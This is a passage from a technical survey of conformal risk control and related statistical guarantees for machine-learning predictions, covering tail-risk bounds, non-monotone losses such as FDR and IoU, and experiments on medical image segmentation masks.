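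Snell and Griffiths derive the method from Bayesian statistics, which can assign a probability to the risk after seeing the data. Their claim that the result holds whatever the user believed beforehand is too strong. Someone who was certain from the start that the risk is 0.5 would still believe it after any calibration result. The derivation assumes that the observed losses reveal nothing about which quantiles of the loss distribution they represent, and strong prior beliefs contradict this. The proof by Vlassis and Thomas now supports the same rule without any prior. Its guarantee is again about how often calibration succeeds, so it doesn't give the astronaut a probability for one particular vehicle either.

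Angelopoulos and colleagues defend the average guarantee because the method is simpler and its risk is within a multiple of 1/n of the target, closer than confidence bounds allow. It also has no δ to choose, and it works for exchangeable data that aren't independent. RCPS and Gaffke's bound need independence, and *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that Snell and Griffiths' derivation also requires future data to be independent of the calibration data and drawn from the same distribution.

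The average guarantee suits anyone who calibrates often or is responsible for many sites. If a company calibrates a tumour detector separately for each of 1,000 hospitals with similar numbers of patients, the total harm depends on the average risk across hospitals, and unusually hard calibration sets offset unusually easy ones. A single hospital that calibrates once doesn't benefit from this averaging.

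Neither guarantee implies the other at the same α. With RCPS at α = δ = 0.1 and B = 1, one calibration set in ten could in principle lead to a risk of 1, so the average risk could be as high as 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Conversely, the average risk can be 0.1 when half of all calibration sets lead to a risk of 0.2 and the rest to a risk of 0. In practice, the margin in RCPS usually keeps its average risk below α.

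### When the average hides the worst images

Both guarantees bound only the expected loss. The table shows three ways to miss an average of 10 per cent of the tumour over 100 images.

| | Average missed share | Missed share that 90 images don't exceed | Average missed share in the worst ten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 images miss 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80 images miss 5%, 20 miss 30% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
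| 90 images miss nothing, ten miss the whole tumour | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |

The third column is a quantile of the loss, known in finance as the value-at-risk. The last column is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst cases. A bound on the quantile limits how many images have a large loss, but not how large those losses are. In the last row, the 90 per cent quantile is 0 even though ten tumours are missed completely. A bound on the CVaR limits the average size of the worst losses and also bounds the quantile, because the average of the worst tenth is never below the 90 per cent quantile.

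Turning the loss into a yes-or-no loss, as in the earlier section on losses, is enough to control a single quantile. For a guarantee about the calibration set in hand, the user can read an upper bound on the quantile from the sorted losses. With 100 calibration images, the number of losses above the true 90 per cent quantile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10. The probability that at least six losses exceed the quantile is 94 per cent, and the probability that at least seven do is 88 per cent. The sixth-largest calibration loss is therefore an upper bound on the quantile with more than 90 per cent confidence, while split conformal prediction would use the tenth-largest.

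*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to the CVaR and other averages of quantiles. It uses the sorted losses to build a bound that holds for all quantiles at once. Averaging this bound over the worst fifth of cases gives a bound on the CVaR of that fifth. The result is conservative because a bound for all quantiles has to be wider than a bound for one, and because above the largest observed loss it has to equal the maximum loss B.

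Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) shrink these bounds in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*. The sorted losses of 200 calibration images divide the range of possible losses into 201 intervals. When the losses of 500 new images fall into these intervals, every possible combination of counts per interval is equally likely. For each combination, the method replaces every new loss with the upper end of its interval and computes the CVaR. The bound is the value that this CVaR stays below with probability 1 − δ.

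Tests of the method used the share of labels missed as the loss. The goal was to keep the average loss at or below 0.4 in the worst fifth of 500 test examples, in at least 90 per cent of 1,000 trials. The table gives the average number of labels per set on MS COCO and on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with 28 possible emotions.

| Method | MS COCO | GoEmotions | Trials that met the limit |
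|---|---|---|---|
| Order statistics (Snell and colleagues) | 7.6 | 15.7 | 100% on both |
| Berk–Jones test (Snell and colleagues) | 6.8 | 11.1 | 100% on both |
| Occupancy method (Shi and colleagues) | 3.3 | 5.4 | 96% and 93% |

On polyp images, the new method also produced sets less than half the size of those from the older methods. Another method, which relies on a large-sample approximation, met the limit in only 84 per cent of trials on each of the three datasets. With 200 calibration examples, only about 40 belong to the worst fifth, which is too few for that approximation.

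The result that all distributions are equally likely holds on average over calibration sets, but the bound uses the losses of one particular set, so applying the result to that set needs a separate proof. For the ordinary mean, this step was Gaffke's conjecture, which stayed open for 21 years. Shi and colleagues give their own proof for the CVaR and other tail measures, and their method met the limit in more than 90 per cent of trials in all six of their main comparisons.

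The CVaR can also be controlled on average over calibration sets, without choosing δ. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, use the fact that, for any number t, the average loss in the worst share 1 − β of cases is at most

t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − β),

with equality for the best choice of t. For a fixed t, the expression is the expected value of a new loss, t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − β), which is still monotone in λ. The conformal risk control rule therefore applies to the new loss without any change.

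With β = 0.9 and t = 0.2, a mask that misses 20 per cent of the tumour or less counts as a loss of 0.2, one that misses 30 per cent counts as 1.2, and one that misses all of it counts as 8.2. The upper bound B therefore rises from 1 to 8.2. Keeping the average missed share in the worst tenth of images at or below 0.4 requires at least 39 calibration images, compared with two for the same limit on the average over all images. The user must choose t using other data, because a choice that depends on the calibration losses would break the guarantee.

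Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a battery operator who forecasts electricity prices and trades accordingly. The threshold scales all of the day's trades up or down, and the limit applies to the average amount of money lost on the worst 10, 5 or 1 per cent of days. Over nine combinations of limit and share of worst days, the measured tail losses were between about 65 and 81 per cent of the limit, so the method was somewhat cautious. The assumed maximum loss was based on the largest losses in the training and validation data. Prices can spike above any previous level, and the guarantee would no longer apply on a day when the loss exceeded that maximum.

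## Losses that can rise as the set grows

A mask that covers the whole image misses no tumour pixel, so it satisfies any limit on the false negative rate. A surgeon who wants to spare healthy tissue needs a limit on wrongly included pixels. Two common losses depend on these pixels. One is the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of returned pixels that are healthy, averaged over images. The other is 1 minus the intersection over union (IoU), where the IoU is the number of pixels in both the returned mask and the true mask, divided by the number in either. Both losses can rise as well as fall as a mask grows, so the proofs behind conformal risk control and RCPS do not cover them.

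### An image with four pixels

A model gives the four pixels of an image, A to D, tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The tumour consists of A and C.

| λ | Returned mask | Share of the mask that is healthy | 1 − IoU | Share of the tumour missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | A, B | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | A, B, C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | A, B, C, D | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

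The missed share only falls as the set grows. The other two losses rise when B enters, fall when C enters and rise again when D enters. Reversing the direction of λ doesn't make them monotone, because they still both rise and fall.

The safe setting for the FDR is also different. It is the empty mask, which by convention contains no wrong pixels, so the search looks for the largest mask that meets the limit, instead of the smallest, and falls back on the empty one. For the IoU, neither the empty mask nor the whole image is safe, because the empty mask has a loss of 1 and the whole image has a loss close to 1 if the tumour is small.

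### The step of the proof that fails

The last step in the proof of conformal risk control is that the new image's loss at the rule's threshold can't exceed its loss at λ*, the threshold a user would pick if they knew the new image's true mask. This step requires a monotone loss, and the healthy share of the mask isn't monotone. In the table, if λ* is 0.6 and the rule returns 0.9, that share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

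Dai, Luo and Li (2025), in *Statistical Management of the False Discovery Rate in Medical Instance Segmentation*, wrongly state that the share of healthy tissue in the mask never rises with λ, and they apply the ordinary rule to this loss on brain scans with tumours. They report that the false discovery rate stayed within the limit on their test images. This can happen when the average loss is well behaved, but the theorem they rely on doesn't cover their loss. As written, their rule also returns the smallest mask that meets the limit, when the user would want the largest.

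### A counterexample made of coin flips

In the paper that introduced conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which the rule can fail badly. At each of 100 thresholds, every example's loss is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and at one last threshold the loss is always 0. The true risk is 0.5 at the first 100 thresholds, so with α = 0.3 only the last one is acceptable.

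With n = 10, the sum of the losses at a threshold, plus 1, must be at most 11 × 0.3 = 3.3, so the rule accepts a threshold with two losses or fewer. Any given threshold has a 56/1,024, or 5.5 per cent, chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 99.6 per cent. When one does, the rule returns a threshold whose true risk is 0.5, so its overall risk is 0.996 × 0.5 = 0.498. The same calculation for larger calibration sets gives the following.

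| Calibration examples | Most losses a threshold can have | Chance that a given unsafe threshold passes | Risk of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.055 | 0.498 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.021 | 0.438 |
| 30 | 8 | 0.0081 | 0.277 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.000016 | 0.0008 |

(The formula in the original proof allows one loss too many when (n+1)α isn't a whole number. It would give 0.002 in the last row, which changes nothing important.)

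This is the multiple-testing problem from the previous section, in which one of 20 unsafe thresholds was likely to look safe by luck. It gets worse with more thresholds. With ten million thresholds and coins that come up 1 nine times in ten, the risk with ten calibration examples is 0.88. Adding calibration data quickly reduces the problem. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that the rule becomes safe in this example once n is large compared with log m/(p − α)², where m is the number of unsafe thresholds and p their true risk. At n = 100 the rule nearly always returns the last threshold, which keeps the risk low but is useless if that threshold corresponds to an empty mask.

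Losses on real masks vary less erratically than coin flips, because two neighbouring thresholds give almost the same mask and almost the same loss. The remedies differ in how much of this regularity they assume.

### Replacing each loss by its worst later value

The simplest remedy makes the loss monotone by force. For each calibration example, replace the loss at λ by the largest loss at λ or at any larger threshold:

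L̃ᵢ(λ) = max of Lᵢ(λ′) over all λ′ ≥ λ.

The new loss never rises as the set grows, so the ordinary rule bounds its expected value by α. The original loss is never above the new one, so the bound also applies to it. As before, the loss at the last threshold must be at most α for every example. In the coin-flip example with n = 10, using the new loss lowers the risk from 0.498 to 0.027, because the rule can stop early only if the last unsafe threshold also has a low average loss on the calibration data.

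For the FDR, the safe end is the empty mask, so "later" masks are the smaller ones. Each mask is assigned the highest loss among itself and all the smaller masks. In the four-pixel image, a third of the mask {A, B, C} is healthy, but its loss counts as 1/2 because half of {A, B} is healthy.

Replacing each mask's loss with the largest loss among it and the smaller masks for the same image can make the chosen masks much too small. If the pixel with the highest predicted probability is healthy, the mask made of that pixel alone has a loss of 1. Every larger mask for the image then also counts as 1, even one that matches the tumour almost perfectly. If this happens in more than a tenth of the images, keeping the average loss below 0.1 requires raising the cut-off until some of those masks are empty.

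A milder version takes the highest later value of the average loss rather than of each example's loss, so a rise in one image's loss matters much less. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this version controls the risk in the limit of infinitely many calibration examples. They leave open whether it does so with a finite number.

### Testing every threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give up the idea that the thresholds have a useful order. They treat each one as a hypothesis to reject:

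1. Fix a finite list of N thresholds before looking at the calibration data. For each one, the hypothesis is that its risk is above α.
2. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis from the average calibration loss. With the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, this is the smallest δ at which the upper confidence bound of the previous section would reach α.
3. Reject hypotheses with a method that limits the chance of even one false rejection to δ. The thresholds whose hypotheses fall are the ones the user may use.

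With probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving threshold has a risk of at most α. Because this holds for all of them at once, the user can reuse the same data to choose the one with the largest masks or the best score on another measure.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest method for step 3. It rejects a hypothesis only if its p-value is at most δ/N, so the chances of false rejection add up to at most δ. The test becomes stricter as N grows. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = δ = 0.1, rejection requires an average calibration loss of at most 0.082 for a single threshold and at most 0.068 for 100 thresholds.

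Fixed sequence testing avoids this drawback if the user can guess which thresholds are safest. It tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. To accept any unsafe threshold, it must first accept the earliest unsafe one in the order, and that happens with probability at most δ. For the FDR, the natural order starts with the highest cut-offs on the model's probabilities.

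With ten coin flips and δ = 0.1, a threshold with no losses has a p-value of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. Bonferroni over 101 thresholds requires a p-value of at most 0.001, so it rejects nothing and the method has to abstain. Fixed sequence testing starts at the safe end and accepts the last threshold. It would accept the next one only if all ten coins came up 0, which has a probability of 1/1,024.

If the risk rises above α and then falls again, a fixed sequence stops at the rise and never reaches the good thresholds beyond it. The IoU is poor at both ends of the threshold range, so nobody knows in advance where to start. In such cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues start from several thresholds, say 20, and test each sequence at level δ/20, or they use separate data to learn a good order. They also describe a scheme that redistributes each rejected hypothesis's share of δ to its neighbours.

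Learn then Test can also tune several parameters together and bound several risks, since it accepts a combination of parameter values only if that combination passes the test for every risk. In one of the paper's examples, an object detector gets simultaneous guarantees on the IoU, the recall and the coverage of its labels. Learn then Test is the most general remedy here, but it needs independently drawn examples, may return no combination, and, like RCPS, keeps the risk further below α than a guarantee on the average risk would need.

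### Stability

Angelopoulos keeps the average guarantee and asks how much the choice of threshold depends on any one example. The answer comes from comparing two average losses over all n+1 examples, including the new one. In the first, each example's loss is computed at the threshold the method chooses from the other n examples. In the second, every loss is computed at a single threshold, which a reference rule chooses using all n+1. The method is β-stable if the expected value of the first average exceeds that of the second by at most β.

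His theorem guarantees that the method's risk is at most α if the reference rule's risk is at most α − β. By exchangeability, the expected average of the left-out losses is the method's risk on a new example, and the expected average of the losses at the reference threshold is the reference rule's risk. Stability limits the difference between the two to β. For a monotone loss, β is zero and the theorem reduces to the ordinary guarantee.

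The coin-flip example is very unstable. With 11 examples and a limit of 0.3, the average loss at the threshold chosen from all of them is about 0.24, because the rule picks a threshold where those 11 have few losses. A left-out example plays no part in that choice, and its expected loss is 0.498. So β is about 0.26, nearly as large as α.

Smooth losses do far better. Suppose that each example's loss changes by at most L per unit of λ, and that the average loss crosses α with a slope of at least s and stays clear of α at all the thresholds that the search passes before it. Adding or removing one example changes the average by at most 1/(n+1), which moves the crossing point by at most 1/(s(n+1)). The loss there changes by at most L times as much, so the excess risk is at most

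L / (s(n+1)).

With L = 2, s = 0.5 and 999 examples, that is 0.004. The conditions on the average loss are plausible for many image tasks, but the healthy share of a single image's mask jumps whenever a pixel enters the mask, going from 0 to 1 if the first pixel is healthy.

Angelopoulos therefore estimates β with the bootstrap. He draws n+1 examples with replacement from the calibration set, runs the leave-one-out comparison on them, repeats this many times and averages the results. The method then uses α minus the estimate as its target. There is no finite-sample proof that the estimate is large enough, and he leaves one to future work. The estimate could be too low because about 63 per cent of the examples in a bootstrap sample have a duplicate in it, so leaving out one copy doesn't remove the example.

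He also tried the method on a classifier that may decline to answer. The error rate among its answers can rise or fall as the confidence threshold increases. With 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below the 90 per cent target without the correction and slightly above it with the correction.

### A price for the number of thresholds

Aldirawi and colleagues leave the ordinary rule alone and work out how wrong it can be. They assume independent examples, losses between 0 and B, and a list of m thresholds of which the last has a risk of at most α. (The risk there has to be low only on average, whereas conformal risk control requires a low loss for every example.) The rule's risk is then at most α + D, where

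D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

The argument is short. At the chosen threshold the average calibration loss is at most α, so the true risk can exceed α only by the gap between the true and the measured risk. That gap is no larger than the largest one anywhere on the list, and Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all m thresholds, bounds the expected size of the largest gap by D. For B = 1 the values are:

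| Calibration examples | D with 100 thresholds | D with 200 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| 5,000 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

D depends much more on the number of examples than on the number of thresholds. At 1,000 examples, going from 100 thresholds to a million raises D only from 0.056 to 0.088, whereas D shrinks as 1/√n. To keep the risk at or below α, the user runs the rule at α − D. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 examples, a limit of 0.1 becomes 0.044, and lowering D to 0.01 takes about 32,000 examples. With the ten coin flips, D is 0.56, which leaves no usable limit.

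They also prove a matching lower bound, showing that the ordinary rule's excess risk can be of order √(log m/n). The construction is a milder version of the coin-flip example. Suppose 99 thresholds each have a true risk of 0.12 and the last has a risk of exactly 0.10, with independent losses of 0 or 1 and 1,000 calibration examples. At α = 0.1, each bad threshold passes with a probability of about 2 per cent, at least one passes 88 per cent of the time, and the rule's risk is about 0.118. The excess in this example, about 0.018, is roughly a third of what D allows. The lower bound applies only to this rule, so another method might do better.

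Knowing more about the loss brings D down. If the loss changes at a limited rate with λ, a version of the bound no longer depends on the number of thresholds. If the standard deviation of the loss is at most 0.1 at every threshold, the bound for 5,000 examples and 200 thresholds falls from 0.027 to 0.005, but the user has to know that limit beforehand.

Aldirawi and colleagues compared the methods in two experiments. The first used simulated data with ten possible labels, a limit of 0.15, 10,000 calibration examples and a loss that combines the share of wrong labels with an uneven penalty on the size of the set. The second used an object detector on MS COCO, with a limit of 0.33, 2,500 calibration photographs and a loss equal to the share of objects missed plus a penalty for returning more than three boxes.

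| Method | Simulation: runs above the limit | Simulation: labels per set | COCO: splits above the limit | COCO: boxes per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 10.5% | 1.26 | 48% | 5.1 |
| Worst later value of each loss | 0% | 1.07 | 2% | 12.6 |
| Ordinary rule at α − D | 0% | 0.64 | 1% | 8.7 |

The ordinary rule guarantees only that the average risk stays within the limit, so it can exceed the limit on 48 per cent of the COCO splits and still meet its guarantee. Its average risk was within the limit in both experiments, at close to 0.33 on COCO and 0.147 in the simulation. The bootstrap correction made little difference on COCO, where 45 per cent of the splits still exceeded the limit, but it cut the share in the simulation to 3 per cent.

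Nor do the set sizes show that one remedy is best. In the simulation the safe setting is the empty set, so a method that returns 0.64 labels instead of 1.26 has thrown away half of its answers. On COCO the guarantee for the third method needs the risk at the last threshold to be at most α − D, which is about 0.29, and the measured risk there was about 0.32. (The paper also defines its boxes so that a more cautious threshold returns fewer of them. The reported sizes go the other way, which suggests that the code ran the search in the opposite direction.)

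### The FDR and the IoU on polyp images

Angelopoulos tested the stability approach on the 1,798 polyp images, with masks from PraNet. To control the FDR, he calibrated on 500 images and chose the largest masks whose average share of healthy tissue met the limit. He estimated β at about 0.00007 from 1,000 bootstrap replicates. Over 100 resamplings of the data, the results with and without the β correction overlapped almost entirely. Learn then Test, with δ = 0.1, gave more cautious masks.

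For 500 examples and 100 thresholds, D would be 0.08, more than a thousand times the estimated correction. D allows for the worst possible distribution, while the bootstrap estimate applies to these polyps and this network, for which the average loss changes smoothly with the threshold. The small estimate is good evidence that the ordinary rule works here, but not a guarantee.

The IoU experiment had no limit α. Neither end of the range is safe, so Angelopoulos chose the cut-off with the lowest average loss on the calibration images. Stability then guarantees that the expected loss on a new image is at most β above that of the best single cut-off. He estimated β as 0.000056 from 100 bootstrap replicates. Again, only the bootstrap supports this value, because his theorem for methods that minimise the average loss requires a convex loss, and the IoU loss isn't convex in the cut-off.

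That guarantee may still leave the user with poor masks. If the best cut-off gives an average IoU of 0.6, the method will come very close to 0.6, and a user who needs 0.8 has to find a better network.

### Shrinking the mask and keeping the denominator fixed

Sometimes a small change to the loss removes the whole difficulty. In *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, Mossina and Friedrich start from the network's own mask and shrink it, either by raising the cut-off on the pixel scores or by peeling off the outer layer of pixels again and again, which they call erosion. They bound

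(healthy pixels left in the shrunken mask) / (all pixels in the original mask).

Removing pixels can only lower the number of healthy pixels in the numerator, and the denominator stays the same, so shrinking the mask never raises this loss. If the network's mask were all four pixels of the earlier example, the loss would be 1/2 for the full mask, then 1/4, 1/4 and 0 as D, C and B are removed in turn. The ordinary healthy share, which divides by the size of the shrunken mask, would be 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 0, so it rises when C is removed.

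They calibrate with the rank rule, as in their tests on growing masks, but here so that at least 90 per cent of new images, on average, have a loss no greater than a chosen tolerance τ. These tests used PraNet's polyp masks, 250 calibration images and ten random splits.

| Tolerance τ | Original masks that already meet it | Area kept when raising the cut-off | Area kept when eroding |
|---|---|---|---|
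| 10% | 79% | 70% | 58% |
| 1% | 17% | 53% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 47% | 11% |

After calibration, 90 to 93 per cent of the masks met the tolerance in every case. Raising the cut-off kept more of the mask than erosion did, which agrees with Davenport's finding that the network's scores work well for inner sets. Much of what the shrinking removes is real tumour, since about 87 per cent of the original masks' area was correct on average, but the better method kept 53 per cent of the area at a tolerance of 1 per cent.

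The paper bounds a quantity that can differ greatly from the FDR. Suppose the original mask has 1,000 pixels and the shrunken one has 40, all of them healthy. The loss is 0.04, which meets a tolerance of 5 per cent, although every remaining pixel is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the shrunken mask likewise contains only false positives.

The user can detect this danger by comparing the areas of the original and shrunken masks. Whenever the tolerance holds, the healthy share of the shrunken mask is at most τ divided by the fraction of the original area that is left. At a tolerance of 1 per cent, a mask that keeps half its area is therefore at most 2 per cent healthy tissue. For the mask that shrank from 1,000 pixels to 40, a tolerance of 5 per cent gives a bound of 125 per cent, which rules nothing out. The 90 per cent guarantee still applies to all images together, so masks that shrink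 this much may break the tolerance more than one time in ten.

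## Image masks: what the guarantees gave in experiments

The guarantees hold no matter how well the segmentation network performs. Tests on real images show how large the masks become and whether the extra pixels fall where a doctor would also be unsure.

### Several polyps in one image

Bates and colleagues applied risk-controlling prediction sets to PraNet's scores for 1,781 polyp images, calibrating on 1,000 and testing on the other 781. The loss was the missed share of each polyp, averaged over the polyps in an image, and both α and δ were 0.1.

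Faint polyps make it hard to find one cut-off for all images. Suppose the scores fall from 0.9 at the centre of a bright polyp to 0.45 at its edge, and from 0.3 to 0.15 for a faint one. To reach the edge of the faint polyp, the cut-off has to drop to 0.15, and at that level the mask of the bright polyp may spread far into healthy tissue. Bates and colleagues therefore rescale the scores before they calibrate:

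1. Blur the score map slightly, so that single noisy pixels don't count as peaks.
2. Find the local peaks and group touching peak pixels into regions.
3. Draw a box around each region.
4. Divide every score inside a box by the highest score in that box. Where boxes overlap, use the lower of the two maxima.

In the example, the edges of both polyps then have a score of 0.5, so one cut-off works for both. But the mask now includes every region's peak at every λ, so no cut-off can remove a false alarm completely.

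The risk stayed at the chosen level, and the average mask was about as large as the average polyp. Bates and colleagues show both results as histograms, without exact figures. The size result is encouraging, but masks that are too large on some images can offset masks that are too small on others in the average.

### Several labels for each pixel of a street scene

Mossina and colleagues also tested their sets of labels for each pixel on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 labels. The sets always include the most probable label, and on this dataset that label alone kept the average share of wrong pixels below 0.05. A limit of 0.01 required an average of 1.23 labels per pixel, and a limit of 0.005 required 2.00.

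Much of the last increase probably comes from the small calibration set. The measured risks were 0.006 and 0.001, each 0.004 below its limit. Conformal risk control adds one imaginary worst-case loss to the calibration losses, and with 250 calibration images, half of the Cityscapes validation set, this lowers the allowed risk by about 0.004. That is four fifths of a limit of 0.005. The sets with 1.23 labels already had a risk of 0.006, so with several thousand calibration images a limit of 0.005 should have required only slightly larger sets.

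The network for ADE20K, which has 150 labels, was much less accurate. Lowering the limit from 0.05 to 0.01 raised the average number of labels per pixel from 2.5 to 15.3.

Mossina and colleagues also bounded the share of street scenes in which too few pixels were right. (Two rows of those results are probably the wrong way round. With α = 0.1, requiring 99 per cent of the pixels to be right took 1.03 labels per pixel, while requiring 95 per cent took 1.27, and a stricter condition can't give smaller sets.)

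Mossina and colleagues colour each pixel by the number of labels in its set to see where the extra labels fall. In their examples, the extra labels lie along the borders between objects, in ambiguous areas, and on small or distant objects. They expect some doubt at the edge of any object because the true boundary is unclear there, but they read doubt far from any edge as a sign that a better network could do better. These observations come from a few example images, not from a count.

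This loss protects distant objects least, because they fill few pixels and every pixel counts equally. If the sets miss every pixel of a pedestrian who fills half a per cent of the picture, the loss rises by only 0.005. Mossina and colleagues suggest giving some labels more weight, or calibrating only on priority labels such as pedestrians and cyclists.

### Widening the outline

The dilation method of Mossina and Friedrich needs only the predicted mask, so it also works with commercial software that doesn't provide its scores. The number of dilation steps indicates how far off the network's outline typically is. On the polyp images, catching 90 per cent of the true pixels in 90 per cent of images took six steps on average. Catching 99.9 per cent of the pixels took about 22 steps in 90 per cent of images and 69 in 95 per cent.

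Mossina and Friedrich also tried the method on the nuclei of white blood cells and on brain scans, with masks from UniverSeg, a general network for medical images. The table gives the average number of steps and the size of the widened mask as a multiple of the original, again for 90 per cent of images.

| Share of true pixels to catch | Blood cells: steps | Blood cells: size | Brain scans: steps | Brain scans: size |
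|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 6.3 | 1.6 | 12.3 | 2.2 |
| 99.9% | 8.4 | 1.9 | 15.4 | 2.2 |

UniverSeg's masks of blood cells nearly met the loosest condition without any widening. On the brain scans, the first four or five steps added more than three quarters of the mask's area, but the last three added almost nothing. This suggests that the masks had already filled most of the image. If so, the sets are valid but give little information about where the structure is.

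The extra pixels form an unbroken band around the predicted outline, where a doctor would expect doubt. In Mossina and Friedrich's polyp example, lowering the cut-off instead added pixels in separate patches of the image. They attribute those patches to noise in PraNet's scores, possibly due to its training, rather than to real uncertainty about the tissue.

But the band is as wide around a sharp edge as around a blurred one, and as wide around a small lesion as around a large one. A six-pixel margin widens a square mask from 100 pixels to 112, which increases its area by 25 per cent. The same margin widens a 20-pixel square mask to 32 pixels, which more than doubles its area. If the network predicts no lesion, there is no outline to widen, and the mask stays empty however many steps the calibration allows.

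### Smoothing the scores along the anatomy

A different remedy is to improve the scores before lowering the cut-off. Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert (2026), in *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks*, let each pixel borrow its score from pixels that look alike. They use DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, to describe every pixel by a list of numbers, and they link each pixel to the 20 others with the most similar descriptions. A link has weight

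w = exp(−50 × distance between the two descriptions),

and the weights at each pixel are then scaled to sum to one. In each step, every pixel's score becomes the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. This is the same calculation as following a random walker from pixel to pixel, hence the name of the method. After ten steps the scores are smoother, and the usual cut-off rule applies to them. The guarantee doesn't depend on DINOv3 being right about the anatomy.

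Gaillochet and colleagues applied conformal risk control to a standard segmentation network, using only 20 calibration images to bound the false negative rate. The table shows the size of the sets at α = 0.1 as a multiple of the size of the network's own mask, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Cut-off on raw scores | Dilation | Cut-off on smoothed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, MRI | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
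| Right ventricle, MRI | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Heart, ultrasound | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Pancreas, CT | 50.6 | 17.4 | 4.3 |

The smoothed scores gave the smallest sets on all four datasets, and the extra pixels in those sets lay closer to the organ. Leaving out the worst 5 per cent of points, the distance between the set's outline and the true outline was between a fifth and a half of the distance with the raw scores. At α = 0.2, the smoothed sets for the heart images were 6 to 12 per cent smaller than the network's own masks, because smoothing can delete stray patches as well as fill gaps, whereas dilation can't delete anything.

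The comparison with dilation isn't quite fair. On the heart images at α = 0.2, the dilated masks caught about 96 per cent of the organ when the target was 80 per cent, so some of their extra size comes from exceeding the target.

The pancreas was hard for every method because the network's own masks contained only 58 per cent of it. Reaching the target with the raw scores meant marking an area 50 times as large as the mask, and even the smoothed sets were more than four times as large.

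Because the calibration set is small, strict targets make the predicted sets very large. With 20 images and α = 0.05, the missed shares of all 20 images may sum to at most 21 × 0.05 − 1 = 0.05, an average of 0.25 per cent per image, so in practice the sets must contain nearly the whole organ. The raw-score sets for the pancreas contained 99.8 per cent of it but were 140 times the size of the original masks, and the smoothed sets were 16 times the size. In a separate test on heart ultrasound at α = 0.1, the smoothed sets contained 99.1 per cent of the heart with ten calibration images, 95.4 per cent with 20 and 92.4 per cent with 100. Under the rule, we would expect about 99, 94.5 and 91 per cent.

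Gaillochet and colleagues chose the number of neighbours, the number of steps and the factor of 50 by looking at results on the calibration images. This breaks exchangeability, so the theorem no longer applies as stated. On the pancreas at α = 0.2, average coverage was 78.0 per cent with the smoothed sets, below the guaranteed 80, and 81.8 per cent with the raw-score sets. Three runs are too few to tell whether the tuning caused the shortfall. The settings do matter, since using 50 smoothing steps instead of ten blurred the scores across the edges of the heart and made the masks worse.

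### One cut-off for easy and hard images

All of these methods choose a single λ for every image, which causes the same problem in each. Suppose 80 images out of 100 are easy and 20 are hard, and α is 0.1. At a cut-off of 0.5, the masks miss 3 per cent of the tumour on easy images and 60 per cent on hard ones, an average of 14.4 per cent. The rule lowers the cut-off until the average is 10 per cent, say at 0.2, where the masks miss 1 per cent on easy images and 46 per cent on hard ones. The easy images get larger masks than they need, and the hard images still lose nearly half of the tumour.

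Marcondes e Resende and colleagues found this pattern when they sorted polyp images by difficulty. Using several cut-offs is a natural response, but each one needs its own calibration examples, so researchers must decide how to divide the data.

Brunekreef and colleagues group pixel locations with similar scores. In photographs of people, the groups formed rings around the centre, because people usually stand near the middle and are harder to recognise near the border. The rings reminded them of Kandinsky's paintings of circles. The rings become noisy when there is little data, so the researchers also fit circles or ellipses directly.

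These methods are designed to give the requested coverage at each location, and they don't bound a loss for a whole mask. The table shows the gap between requested and actual coverage, averaged over 20 confidence levels and all locations. The last column gives the best result from three ways of forming the groups, and the best way differed from row to row.

| Calibration data | Each location separately | All locations together | Grouped locations |
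|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20,000 photographs | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.064 |
| People, 100 photographs | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.060 |
| Pancreas, CT scans of 77 patients | 0.217 | 0.177 | 0.145 |
| Pancreas, CT scans of 27 patients | 0.249 | 0.175 | 0.152 |

With 20,000 photographs, calibrating each location separately worked best, but a hospital is unlikely to have that many. With 100 photographs, grouping cut the error by about a third compared with pooling everything. On the pancreas the gain was smaller, and the remaining gap of about 15 percentage points is too large to rely on the stated level. Grouping by position also doesn't separate easy patients from hard ones, because pixels at the same position get the same cut-off whether the scan is clear or blurred.

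### Warning a reviewer where the mask may be wrong

Doctors increasingly check masks instead of drawing them, so Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026), in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, leave the mask unchanged and mark the pixels where it may be wrong. These pixels can be tumour that the mask missed or healthy tissue that it included. Widening the mask addresses only missed tumour, while shrinking it, as in *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, addresses only wrongly included tissue.

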